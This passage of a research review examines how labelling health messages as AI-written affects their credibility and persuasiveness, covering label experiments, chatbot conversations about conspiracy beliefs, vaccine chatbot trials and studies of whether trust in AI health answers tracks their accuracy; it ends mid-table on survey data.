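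Most of the evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Germany. Altay and Gilardi's estimates were negative in both countries they studied. They cite a survey in which Americans said they would feel negatively about people who shared AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. No label experiment described here tested a health message in Latin America, Africa or South Asia.

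The effect of crediting AI can also depend on the other texts people see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles. Crediting the profiles to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. Altay and Gilardi report that a penalty for AI headlines in earlier work was 3.6 percentage points when people saw both kinds of label and 1.9 when they saw only one. Most health experiments showed each person one text under one label, so they may understate the penalty on a social media feed where labeled and unlabeled posts appear together.

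Small samples may explain many of the failures to replicate. To show that a label carries a larger penalty with one kind of reader than another, a researcher has to compare two differences, and the result is noisier than either difference alone. Detecting the difference between a penalty of d = 0.2 for one kind of reader and zero for another takes about 800 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 altogether, and few of the health experiments were close to that size.

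### A design that could separate credibility from the rest

If credibility alone explains the effect of crediting AI, an AI should have the same effect as a human whom people find equally credible. To test this, researchers could first run a pilot study in which people rate the expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill of the AI and of several humans, such as a medical student, a freelance health writer and a pharmacy assistant. They would then show three groups the same text, credited to the AI, to the human with the closest ratings, or to no one.

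The texts would vary in the ways the other explanations consider important:

- Some would be general, and others would address the reader's own medical history. If uniqueness neglect is at work, the AI should lose more than the matched human on the personal texts.
- Some would explain how to act, and others why. If people respond to a lack of intention, the AI should lose more on the second.
- Some would describe who drafted and checked the text, and others would say nothing. If readers assume that nobody supervised the AI, the description should help it more than it helps the human.

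If the AI and the matched human received the same penalty in every version, that would support credibility alone as the explanation. This comparison is more informative than statistically adjusting for credibility ratings, which may partly reflect how much people liked the message.

Matching on rating scales has a weakness of its own, because "honest" may mean something different for a machine. Researchers could match on behavior instead. They could ask people to estimate a quantity, such as the chance of a side effect, show them the source's estimate, and let them revise their own:

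weight given to the source = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (source's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that the chance is 10%, learns that the source puts it at 2%, and settles on 6% has given the source a weight of 0.5. This is close to the weighting that Birnbaum and Stegner inferred from people's judgements of used cars. A medical student and a chatbot with the same average weight would be equally credible in practice, even if people rated them differently on a credibility scale designed for managers.

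## Do lower ratings make AI-written messages less persuasive?

Lower ratings apparently don't make written AI messages much less persuasive. The most direct test so far measured people's opinions before and after they read a text, and their opinions changed about as much with an AI label as without one. The evidence on conversations is mixed. In one experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, a language model wrote the replies to both groups, but people who thought they were debating a person lost nearly twice as much confidence in the theory as people who knew they were debating a chatbot.

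### Rating a message and being changed by it

Most label experiments on public health messages measured perceived message effectiveness or another rating of the text, not whether readers' beliefs changed. When researchers do measure beliefs, the effect of a label on persuasion is a difference between two changes:

effect of the label = (belief after − belief before, with the label) − (belief after − belief before, without it)

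Ratings may be especially misleading about AI labels. A rating question asks readers to judge the text, and learning that a machine wrote it gives them an obvious reason to lower the score. But the label does not erase what they may have learned from the message, such as that a flu shot helps protect a frail grandparent. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that perceived effectiveness may overstate persuasion, because people give socially desirable answers or because the question is hypothetical.

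Among the health experiments, the one by Karinshak and colleagues comes closest to showing a gap between ratings and persuasion. Their AI label lowered ratings of GPT-3's messages but left attitudes toward vaccination about the same. This is weak evidence, because one short message may not have changed anyone's attitude, in which case the label had no effect to reduce. A good test needs a message that changes attitudes when it has no AI label.

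### Policy arguments under three labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, tested messages that did persuade people. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a position on one of four policy issues, read a short argument for it, and rated their support again. The issues were geoengineering, drug imports, college athlete salaries and social media platform liability. The researchers chose them because few people hold firm views on them, which leaves room for persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They credited the same text to an AI model, a human or no one. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the labels described both the AI and the human as experts trained in US policy.

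The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The table shows how much the label changed that shift.

| Comparison | Difference in opinion change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human expert | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against human expert, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

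The first row is the most relevant to disclosure rules, because human-written text would normally carry no label. Its interval rules out a loss of more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the arguments' effect. A loss of that size is about 0.11 standard deviations, smaller than the penalty of about 0.25 that Beckmann and colleagues found in ratings of a flu vaccine text. The difference may be small partly because 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the text.

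The other two rows allow for a larger penalty. Compared with a human expert label, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by nearly 3 points, or almost 4 among people who believed the label. Older people also reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one in Gallegos and colleagues' subgroup analysis (b = −3.13, P = 0.044), although their abstract lists age among the characteristics that did not change the result.

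Neither persuasion nor ratings fell in the experiment. Participants judged the text equally accurate under all three labels and were equally willing to share it. The experiment therefore does not show that messages stay persuasive when their ratings fall. Calling the model an "expert" may have prevented the drop in ratings that a plain "AI-generated" label produces in other studies.

### A less competent author, but the same advice

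*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports that disclosing AI authorship lowered ratings of the author's competence but not of the text, though the researchers did not measure beliefs. The four studies had 3,308 American participants and used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. In the first, people read proposals for dealing with problems such as pandemic preparedness or fake news, written by either ChatGPT or a human expert. When the author was not named, participants rated the two about equally competent (5.35 for the AI and 5.32 for the human, out of 7). When the author was named, the AI's rating fell to 4.95 and the human's was 5.47. Disclosure did not affect participants' willingness to share the text either.

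Two further studies used personal goals, half of which related to health (exercising more, quitting smoking and eating better). ChatGPT wrote all the advice, and half of the participants learned this.

| Study | Competence, author unnamed | Competence, AI named | d | Intention to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 people, each choosing a goal that mattered to them | 5.67 | 5.24 | −0.39 | No significant difference (P = 0.46) |
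| 800 people, each given a goal at random | 5.62 | 5.32 | −0.28 | No significant difference (P = 0.11) |

The finding on intentions is less secure than the finding on competence. Böhm and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether the effects were small enough to ignore. The tests supported "no meaningful effect" for ratings of the text but were inconclusive for the intention to follow it. The methods section also says that people in the disclosed groups rated the text without knowing who wrote it. That would make the result meaningless, but the rest of the paper suggests that the sentence was meant to describe the undisclosed groups.

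*Me vs. the machine* reports the opposite result. Participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they thought ChatGPT, rather than another online worker, had written it. They also recommended following less of it. The different comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Naming a human author could have raised the ratings in this study, while Böhm and colleagues compared the named AI with an unnamed author.

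A low opinion of the source may matter more when people choose whom to ask for advice. In Böhm's last study, 1,004 people read and rated advice from an AI and from a human expert, then chose which of the two should advise them on a new problem. Among people who had not learned which advice came from the AI, only 23% chose the AI. Among those who had, 32% did, and they were more likely to choose it the more they had preferred its text. AI advice can't persuade people who avoid it, and an experiment that shows everyone the text can't measure that loss.

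*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes work by Gamage and colleagues in which labels on synthetic social media posts changed people's beliefs about whether AI was involved but had little effect on how much they engaged with the posts.

### What may not carry over from policy to health

People can change their opinion about college athletes' pay without having to do anything, but a parent who comes to favor a vaccine still has to book an appointment and take the child. A family doctor or a national vaccination committee also has more standing than an unnamed policy expert, and the rating penalty for AI has been larger when the human source was well regarded.

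The style of the arguments may matter too. Gallegos and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, and they suggest that doubts about the author reduce the persuasiveness of such factual texts less than usual. They expect a larger reduction for messages that imitate a personal, human voice. Many health campaigns rely on messages of this kind, such as a patient's account of an illness.

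The effect of personal relevance is harder to predict. Dual-process models imply that people who care about a topic attend more to the arguments and less to the source. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites a rival account by Eun-Ju Lee, in which careful readers use the source as further evidence. If Lee is right, a worried patient may give more weight to an AI label than a casual reader does.

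### Debating a chatbot about a conspiracy theory

A chatbot can answer objections, so people deal directly with the source and can form an impression of it as they talk. In the best-known experiments, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, the model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Confidence fell much more than it usually does after corrections, with an effect size (d) of 0.79 in one experiment and 1.15 in the other.

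Participants knew they were talking to an AI and believed it was neutral, so the result could have come from the facts, from trust in a neutral machine, or from being listened to patiently. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time, with 1,290 people in the first study.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
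| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's persuasive aim disclosed in advance | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. There, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy. The content therefore mattered most, which supports the idea that strong arguments can persuade people whatever they think of the author.

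The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Disclosing the AI's aim might have reduced persuasion by several points without the experiment detecting it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a similar disclosure did reduce persuasion on policy. Participants also knew in every version that they were talking to an AI, so the study can't show whether the same facts would persuade people more if they came from a person.

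Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the conversation reduced belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points compared with discussing something unrelated.

### When people think the chatbot is a person

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the replies in both groups. About half of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims. Neither the label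 nor a more humanlike tone significantly changed these effects.

The weakness is that the label "expert" does not specify a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ between those who thought the partner was human and those who suspected an AI, though these two groups were not randomly assigned.

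Ballot and colleagues reached a different result with 554 American and British adults who had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine. One group debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot labeled as AI. A second group debated them with a partner they believed was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this plausible, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies for both groups and reworded them to sound human. A third group discussed the fire department.

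| Group | Change in belief, in points | Share who ended up doubting the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | +0.8 | Under 1% |
| Partner labeled as AI | −7.1 | 12% |
| Partner labeled as human | About −12.9 | 18% |

The human label was more persuasive than the AI label by 5.88 points (d = 0.30, confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). The difference between 12% and 18% was not statistically significant. Expertise does not explain the human advantage, since none of the three supposed partners had medical training. Participants rated the human partner as more neutral than the AI (d = 0.52), and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in persuasion. But they rated neutrality after the debate, so people who had changed their minds may have thought better of the partner who persuaded them.

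Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less judged by a machine and to consider it more objective, as the machine heuristic suggests. Instead, participants found the AI partner slightly more threatening to their freedom (d = 0.26) and their self-image (d = 0.24). Within the AI group, people who believed more strongly in machine superiority changed their minds more, but the researchers measured those beliefs after the debate too.

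Part of the gap may exist because the study excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of those who would otherwise have been in that group. If they had reacted like the AI group, the gap with them included would have been about 4 points, and if they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been under 2. Removing skeptics may also have left a more persuadable group. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs, age and education, but they could still have differed in gullibility.

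The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If the true advantage of a human partner is about 6 points and only 45% of Boissin's "expert" group thought their partner was human, the expected difference between the labels is about 2.6 points. Based on the precision of its other estimates, a study of that size would miss such a difference about four times in ten. Ballot and colleagues propose two further explanations, that AI labels reduce persuasion more on health topics and that people had become more suspicious of chatbots by the time of their study. A single experiment that included both health and other topics could test the first explanation.

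Boissin and colleagues also cite another team's working paper, in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when they were attributed to a human expert. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which found that human sources were not consistently better than AI sources at changing attitudes and behavior.

### Vaccine chatbots against ordinary leaflets

A health department also needs to know whether a chatbot works better than the material it already has. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had, or might not have had, the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. Parents first rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year,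 and the average was only 27 out of 100. About a week later, they spent at least three minutes reading government material or talking with one of two GPT-4o chatbots, or did neither. One chatbot wrote in its usual style and the other in short, conversational messages.

The table shows the effects on intention compared with parents who did neither.

| Material | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
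|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | d = 0.53 | Still higher | d = 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | d = 0.48 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | d = 0.33 | Still higher | No detectable effect |

None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. Parents found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the government material and spent over a minute longer with it, but here again, the better-rated source did not change their intentions more.

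The trial compared whole packages, so the difference could come from the text, the format or the public agency behind the leaflet. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups before the first outcome question, and only 893 of the 1,297 answered after 45 days. An effect of d = 0.17 is so small that the trial might have missed a similar effect from the chatbots.

AI did somewhat better in other comparisons. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) found that a chatbot increased people's intention to take a stool test by 5.8 points more than patient material written by experts (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.0), and a single AI-written message increased it by 4.8 points more. Neither increased the intention to have a colonoscopy, which takes far more effort, more than the expert material did. In an American trial that Sehgal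 and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 chatbot increased parents' HPV vaccination intentions more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and reported their intentions in the same session.

The strongest evidence on behavior comes from a trial with a weaker comparison, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China, to two weeks of access to a vaccine chatbot or to the usual local promotion. The final analysis included 2,671 parents of girls.

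| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated or booked an appointment | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% (no significant difference in change) |
| High confidence in the vaccine | 66.5% | 60.3% (no significant difference in change) |

Parents' behavior changed, but their stated willingness and confidence did not change measurably more than the other group's. Nearly three-quarters were already willing before the trial, so the chatbot may have helped them act on that intention, for example by answering questions about price and where to book. Most of the gain was in appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose by the end. The trial does not show that a chatbot works better than a good leaflet, because the other parents received nothing new.

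Chatbots from before ChatGPT had mixed results. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports trials from the first half of 2022 with 2,045 people responsible for unvaccinated children or older adults in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. After a week, fewer chatbot users in Thailand had lost confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness (4.3% against 17%). But more users in Hong Kong had become less willing to vaccinate their children (26% against 12%), and more in Singapore had lost confidence in the vaccine's safety (29% against 10%).

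It is also unclear how much the conversation itself adds. In Costello's second study, one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, and in the colorectal trial a single message did about as well as the chatbot. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message on British politics. The results may differ because of how well the single message fits the reader, since Costello's message addressed the reader's own stated reasons.

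### Language models against human persuaders

Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons between persuasion by language models and by people, from 7 studies published up to May 2025 with 17,422 participants. The average difference was close to zero (Hedges' g = 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09, where positive values favor the model). Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

The results varied a lot around the average, and an estimated 76% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 76%). Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the variation. None was significant by itself, but together they explained 82% of it. In that combined analysis, models did better in conversations than with single messages (by 0.49), and better on health than on politics (by 0.22).

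These moderators are not reliable, because the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It also implies that the older GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. This suggests that the analysis fitted noise, a risk Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge.

There is even less evidence on health, with only four results, all from single messages. Two of them, Karinshak's comparisons of GPT-3 with the CDC, measured perceived message effectiveness, so the pooled average mixes ratings with changes in opinion and behavior. The newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations behind current models, so the analysis probably understates what models can do now.

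If models and people write equally persuasive messages on average, even a modest penalty from an AI label could determine whose messages work better in practice. Ballot's gap of d = 0.30 is much larger than the average difference between models and people.

### Does the effect of an AI label fade?

If people stop connecting a claim with a distrusted author, as the sleeper effect predicts, an AI label should matter less over time. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Gallegos and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues, and Ballot and colleagues measured responses only once, right after the message or conversation. The studies with longer follow-ups did not vary the label. In the British political experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with AI remained after a month, but there was no matching human-label group to show whether the label affected how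 quickly the effect faded.

A label also has to reduce persuasion before its effect can wear off. On Gallegos's evidence, labeling a factual text reduces persuasion little. Ballot's experiment is a better starting point for testing whether the effect fades, though people who debate an AI for three rounds may remember that it was an AI far longer than they would remember a label on a leaflet.

A direct test could follow the schedule of the HPV vaccine trial, with beliefs measured a week before reading, immediately afterwards, and again after 15 and 45 days. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a persuasive vaccine text with an AI label above it, with an AI label below it, with a doctor's name below it or with no label, and a fifth group would read nothing. Two calculations would then separate the possibilities:

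relative fading = (unlabeled − AI-labeled belief, immediately) − (unlabeled − AI-labeled belief, at 45 days)

absolute sleeper effect = (change in belief from immediately after reading to 45 days, AI-labeled) − (the same change, no text)

The first figure would be positive if the label's penalty had shrunk for any reason, but the second would be positive only if the labeled text itself had become more persuasive. At each follow-up, after the belief questions, participants would say who they thought had written the text. Researchers could then check whether the people who had forgotten the label were the ones whose beliefs had shifted. If the classic explanation holds, the second figure should be larger when the label came after the text.

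Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose the label reduces persuasion by d = 0.1 at first and has no effect after 45 days, and people's answers at the two times correlate at 0.7. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 940 people per group at the final survey. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the HPV trial, researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,400 per group, or about 7,000 in all.

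## Does the credibility people give AI health text follow its accuracy?

The evidence so far suggests that the credibility people give AI health text follows its accuracy only loosely. In the most direct test, lay readers trusted physician-approved AI answers slightly more than the ones physicians doubted, but they trusted the doubted answers about as much as real doctors' replies. In a Chinese experiment, an AI label made people believe true health posts less and false ones more.

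Source-effects theory is compatible with both results, because it describes how credible a source seems. Hovland and Weiss could show that students believed Oppenheimer over *Pravda* about atomic submarines without knowing which of them was right. Relying on a source serves the audience only if the cue they go by tends to accompany accurate information. A simple ratio shows how useful a cue is:

value of a cue = share of accurate texts that have it / share of inaccurate texts that have it

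Suppose that 80% of accurate health leaflets are confident, technical and well spelled, but only 20% of inaccurate ones are. Because this style is four times as common among accurate leaflets, a reader who first thought a leaflet as likely to be wrong as right should be 80% sure of it after noticing the style. If language models then give 95% of both kinds the same style, it is no longer evidence of accuracy, and a reader who still relies on it will feel 80% sure when only 50% is justified.

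If AI-written health texts are wrong more often than the alternatives, readers are right to trust them less when they are labeled as AI. If they are wrong less often, the label leads readers to discount good advice. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy to tell whether the average drop in credibility reflects prejudice or good sense, and most label experiments did not vary accuracy.

### Doctors' replies and GPT-3's

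Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether the credibility people give AI health text follows its accuracy in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth three points, "maybe" two and "no" one. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 out of 12 counted as high accuracy and the rest as low.

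GPT-3 was released in 2020 and is several generations behind current models, so its 44% failure rate is a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong today. Readers' reactions to doubtful but well-written answers may have changed less.

About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person read ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written the answers. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy AI answers, which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

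In the second experiment, a new group rated the answers without being told who wrote them.

| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

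The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers in the first four rows, while the low-accuracy ones scored significantly higher only for ease of understanding. There were no significant differences in the last row. Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the low-accuracy ones, but the gap in trust was 0.20 points (d of about 0.2), too small to give much protection to a patient deciding what to do.

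The title's claim that people trusted the answers "despite low accuracy" may mislead, because the low-accuracy group includes vague or incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. Even an answer that got a "maybe" from three physicians and a "yes" from the fourth went into that group. For example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drain. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson has no way to see that this sensible-sounding answer misses the point.

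The physicians' accuracy scores may also reflect a source effect, because the physicians knew they were rating AI text. Three of them also rated the doctors' replies, knowing which were which, and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of the three measures. The two panels were small and made up of different people, so some of the contrast may come from the individuals. Still, if the blind panel was right, GPT-3's answers were about as accurate as the doctors' overall, and it was reasonable for readers to trust both about equally. Studies of whether trust follows accuracy therefore need to hide the source from the people who judge accuracy.

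In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told each participant that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI had written all the answers. The labels made little difference to most ratings. Crediting a doctor raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers, compared with either of the other labels, but had no detectable effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones (P = 0.49). Shekar and colleagues suggest that good content and a trusted name reinforce each other, which would mean that a doctor's name does not make people trust bad advice more. But with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the low-accuracy answers, and it did not establish that the label's effect differed between high- and low-accuracy answers.

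Participants were also mostly aged 18 to 49, imagined being the patient, and saw a single answer to each question, whereas a doctor in a real consultation would normally ask the patient questions too.

### Signs of expertise that anyone can now produce

Readers in the second experiment found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies, although the three sets did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score. The doctors' replies read as if they were written in a hurry. One, on how a football player should tape his fingers, has several misspellings and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3's answer to the same question is neatly written.

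Readers have long taken tidy prose, technical terms and a confident tone as signs that an author knows the subject, which made some sense when such writing took training or money to produce. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, explains that language models weaken this connection because they produce text by predicting likely words and can do so in an expert style on any topic. The same process can produce invented clinical details or references to papers that do not exist, often in the same confident tone as the rest of the text. In one assessment that Nan reviews, ChatGPT's answers about vaccination myths were well organized and sounded like public health messages, but some contained factual errors or misleading accounts of cause and effect.

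A health rumor is usually a bare claim, but an AI model that agrees with it may add a mechanism, scientific vocabulary and a moral. People find claims with a causal story more plausible and remember them better. In dual-process terms, readers who process the message carefully will find arguments in it, so thinking harder does not necessarily protect them.

A model can also repeat a false claim without showing where it came from. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, that put more than a million prompts to nine leading language models. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. A reader might discount such a claim in an anonymous forum post, but when a model restates it without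 mentioning the forum, the reader has only the model's prose to judge it by.

Nan points out that developers have added training and retrieval methods that reduce such errors, and that studies of older models may overstate the failures of newer ones. A lower error rate makes trust in AI text more reasonable on average, but it does not help readers identify the remaining wrong answers, which no longer differ in style from correct ones.

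People seem to find AI text more believable than they used to. The International Panel on the Information Environment pooled 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, in a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies report higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text. This could reflect better writing by the models, readers' growing familiarity with AI text, or changes in what researchers test.

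### Forged doctors

A forged video gives health advice a named human source, whereas readers of a generated leaflet may not attribute it to anyone in particular. As Nan describes, current tools can produce realistic audio and video of clinicians, health officials or patients giving advice they never gave, and a language model can write the script.

A forged message from a real physician works through the source effects that the theory describes. Viewers see a physician, infer expertise and goodwill, and become less skeptical. Their only mistake is believing that the physician said it. Unlike an invented "AI nurse", the forgery also draws on a real person's record, including any past statements that would make the new message seem sincere. A doctor known for caution about supplements would be especially useful to impersonate when selling them, because the audience could not attribute the endorsement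 to an expected bias.

Short video clips also make forgery easier, because they require little material to fake and people who watch only briefly have little chance of noticing an odd lip movement. Viewers rarely watched the clinicians' holiday-travel clips for even three seconds.

The Panel's meta-analysis found that people became more skeptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes, during the same years that AI text gained credibility. This skepticism protects viewers from forgeries, but it may also lead them to doubt genuine clinicians, whose videos look much the same. Researchers can tell whether viewers are becoming more discerning or just more suspicious only if they test both real and forged videos and measure the gap in belief between them.

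### A label that helped the false posts

Governments and platforms want AI labels partly so that readers will examine generated text more closely. If labels had this effect, they would lower belief in false claims but not in true ones. Altay and Gilardi found that labels on news headlines lowered belief in both, as general suspicion would. An experiment with Chinese health posts found neither pattern.

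The researchers took debunked rumors about food safety and disease prevention from a national platform's expert-reviewed lists and had GPT-4 write posts about them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. For true posts, GPT-4 rewrote the debunking article in a conversational tone and kept its scientific argument. For false posts, it imitated a pseudo-scientific post promoting the rumor. Two researchers checked every text. After a pretest with 50 people, the team kept four true and four false posts, on foods said to cause cancer, washing food, heart health and preventing eye disease.

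Between March and May 2024, 433 people recruited through the survey platform Credamo read all eight posts and rated the reliability of each from 1 to 5. Each post randomly carried either no label or a red line at the top that read, in translation, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew in advance that only some of the posts were correct.

The statistical model put true posts 0.209 points lower with the label than without it. The coefficient for the interaction between labeling and truth was 0.922 in size, which implies the effect on false posts:

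effect on true posts = −0.209

effect on false posts = −0.209 + 0.922 = +0.713

The label therefore made false posts considerably more believable and raised the average rating of all eight posts by about 0.25 points. The pretest had selected true posts rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so the two groups may have been as little as one point apart before labeling. Narrowing that gap by 0.92 points would have removed much of readers' ability to tell true posts from false ones.

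The researchers propose that readers respond to the label in two stages. At first it triggers the machine heuristic, so a falsehood that sounds factual seems objective and readers accept it. Readers who then think further notice that a machine lacks warmth and human accountability, and they rate the explanations in the true posts lower. The researchers did not measure either stage. Their account also has to assume that the first stage dominates for false posts and the second for true ones, and it would be about as easy to argue the reverse.

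A simpler possibility is that the label made people unsure. Someone who does not know what "detected as being generated by AI" implies about a post may choose a rating nearer the middle of the scale, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones. That fits the direction of both changes, though it does not by itself explain why ratings of the false posts moved more than three times as far. Asking participants how sure they were of each rating would help to test this idea. The label may also have given readers another explanation for a post's tone. If they normally take overheated prose as a sign that the writer is a crank, they would have less reason to do so after learning that a machine wrote it.

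The AI label lowered credibility ratings of true posts more among readers with more negative views of AI. It also raised their ratings of false posts about food, but by less than it raised other readers' ratings, a gap that did not appear for false posts about disease. How much a topic mattered to readers made no consistent difference, whereas dual-process models would predict that involved readers rely less on a label.

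There are several reasons to wait for a replication before building on this result:

- Its size is unusual. On five-point scales, the AI labels in the health experiments described earlier lowered ratings by about 0.4 points at most compared with no label, and none raised them by anything like 0.7.
- Only four false posts were involved, and GPT-4 wrote them to order. Real rumors come from people who want to be believed. The true posts were also rebuttals, so the two kinds differed in genre as well as truth.
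- The red warning resembles a platform's automatic detection notice more than an author's own disclosure. The word "detected" could suggest that somebody had been caught, or that a system had already inspected the post.
- The participants were Chinese internet users, and the researchers suggest that more favorable attitudes to AI in China explain why their result differs from Western ones. No comparison group from another country took part, so this remains a guess.

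Across the studies that the Panel pooled, labels lowered perceived credibility modestly on average, but the effects varied widely with the medium, design and context. The summary advises against relying on labels alone. Giving people correct information before they saw the falsehood worked most consistently, and in studies after 2020 it made the falsehood seem less accurate by a small to moderate amount. This makes sense if readers cannot judge the claim, because a correction gives them information about the claim itself, not just about its author as a label does.

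### How many people use AI for health, and how much they trust it

Outside experiments, people choose whether to ask a chatbot. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific. Of these, 63 (21.2%) used chatbots for health information, while 98% used search engines. Among the chatbot users, 48.4% followed the advice and 19.4% checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, even though people rated the sources about the same for quality and trustworthiness. Because the survey included so few chatbot users, the true share who follow the advice could plausibly be between about 36% and 61%.

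Chatbot users acted on the advice less often but also checked it less often, so their behavior is hard to call either cautious or careless. Some may have asked only out of curiosity, which would lower both rates.

National surveys since then have found wider use. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* covers a Pew Research Center survey from October 2025, and HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers one by Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofit organizations. The health policy organization KFF ran one poll in late winter (KFF, 2026) and another in May (KFF, 2026). The newest figures are in Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026).

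| Survey dates | US adults surveyed | What counted as use | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
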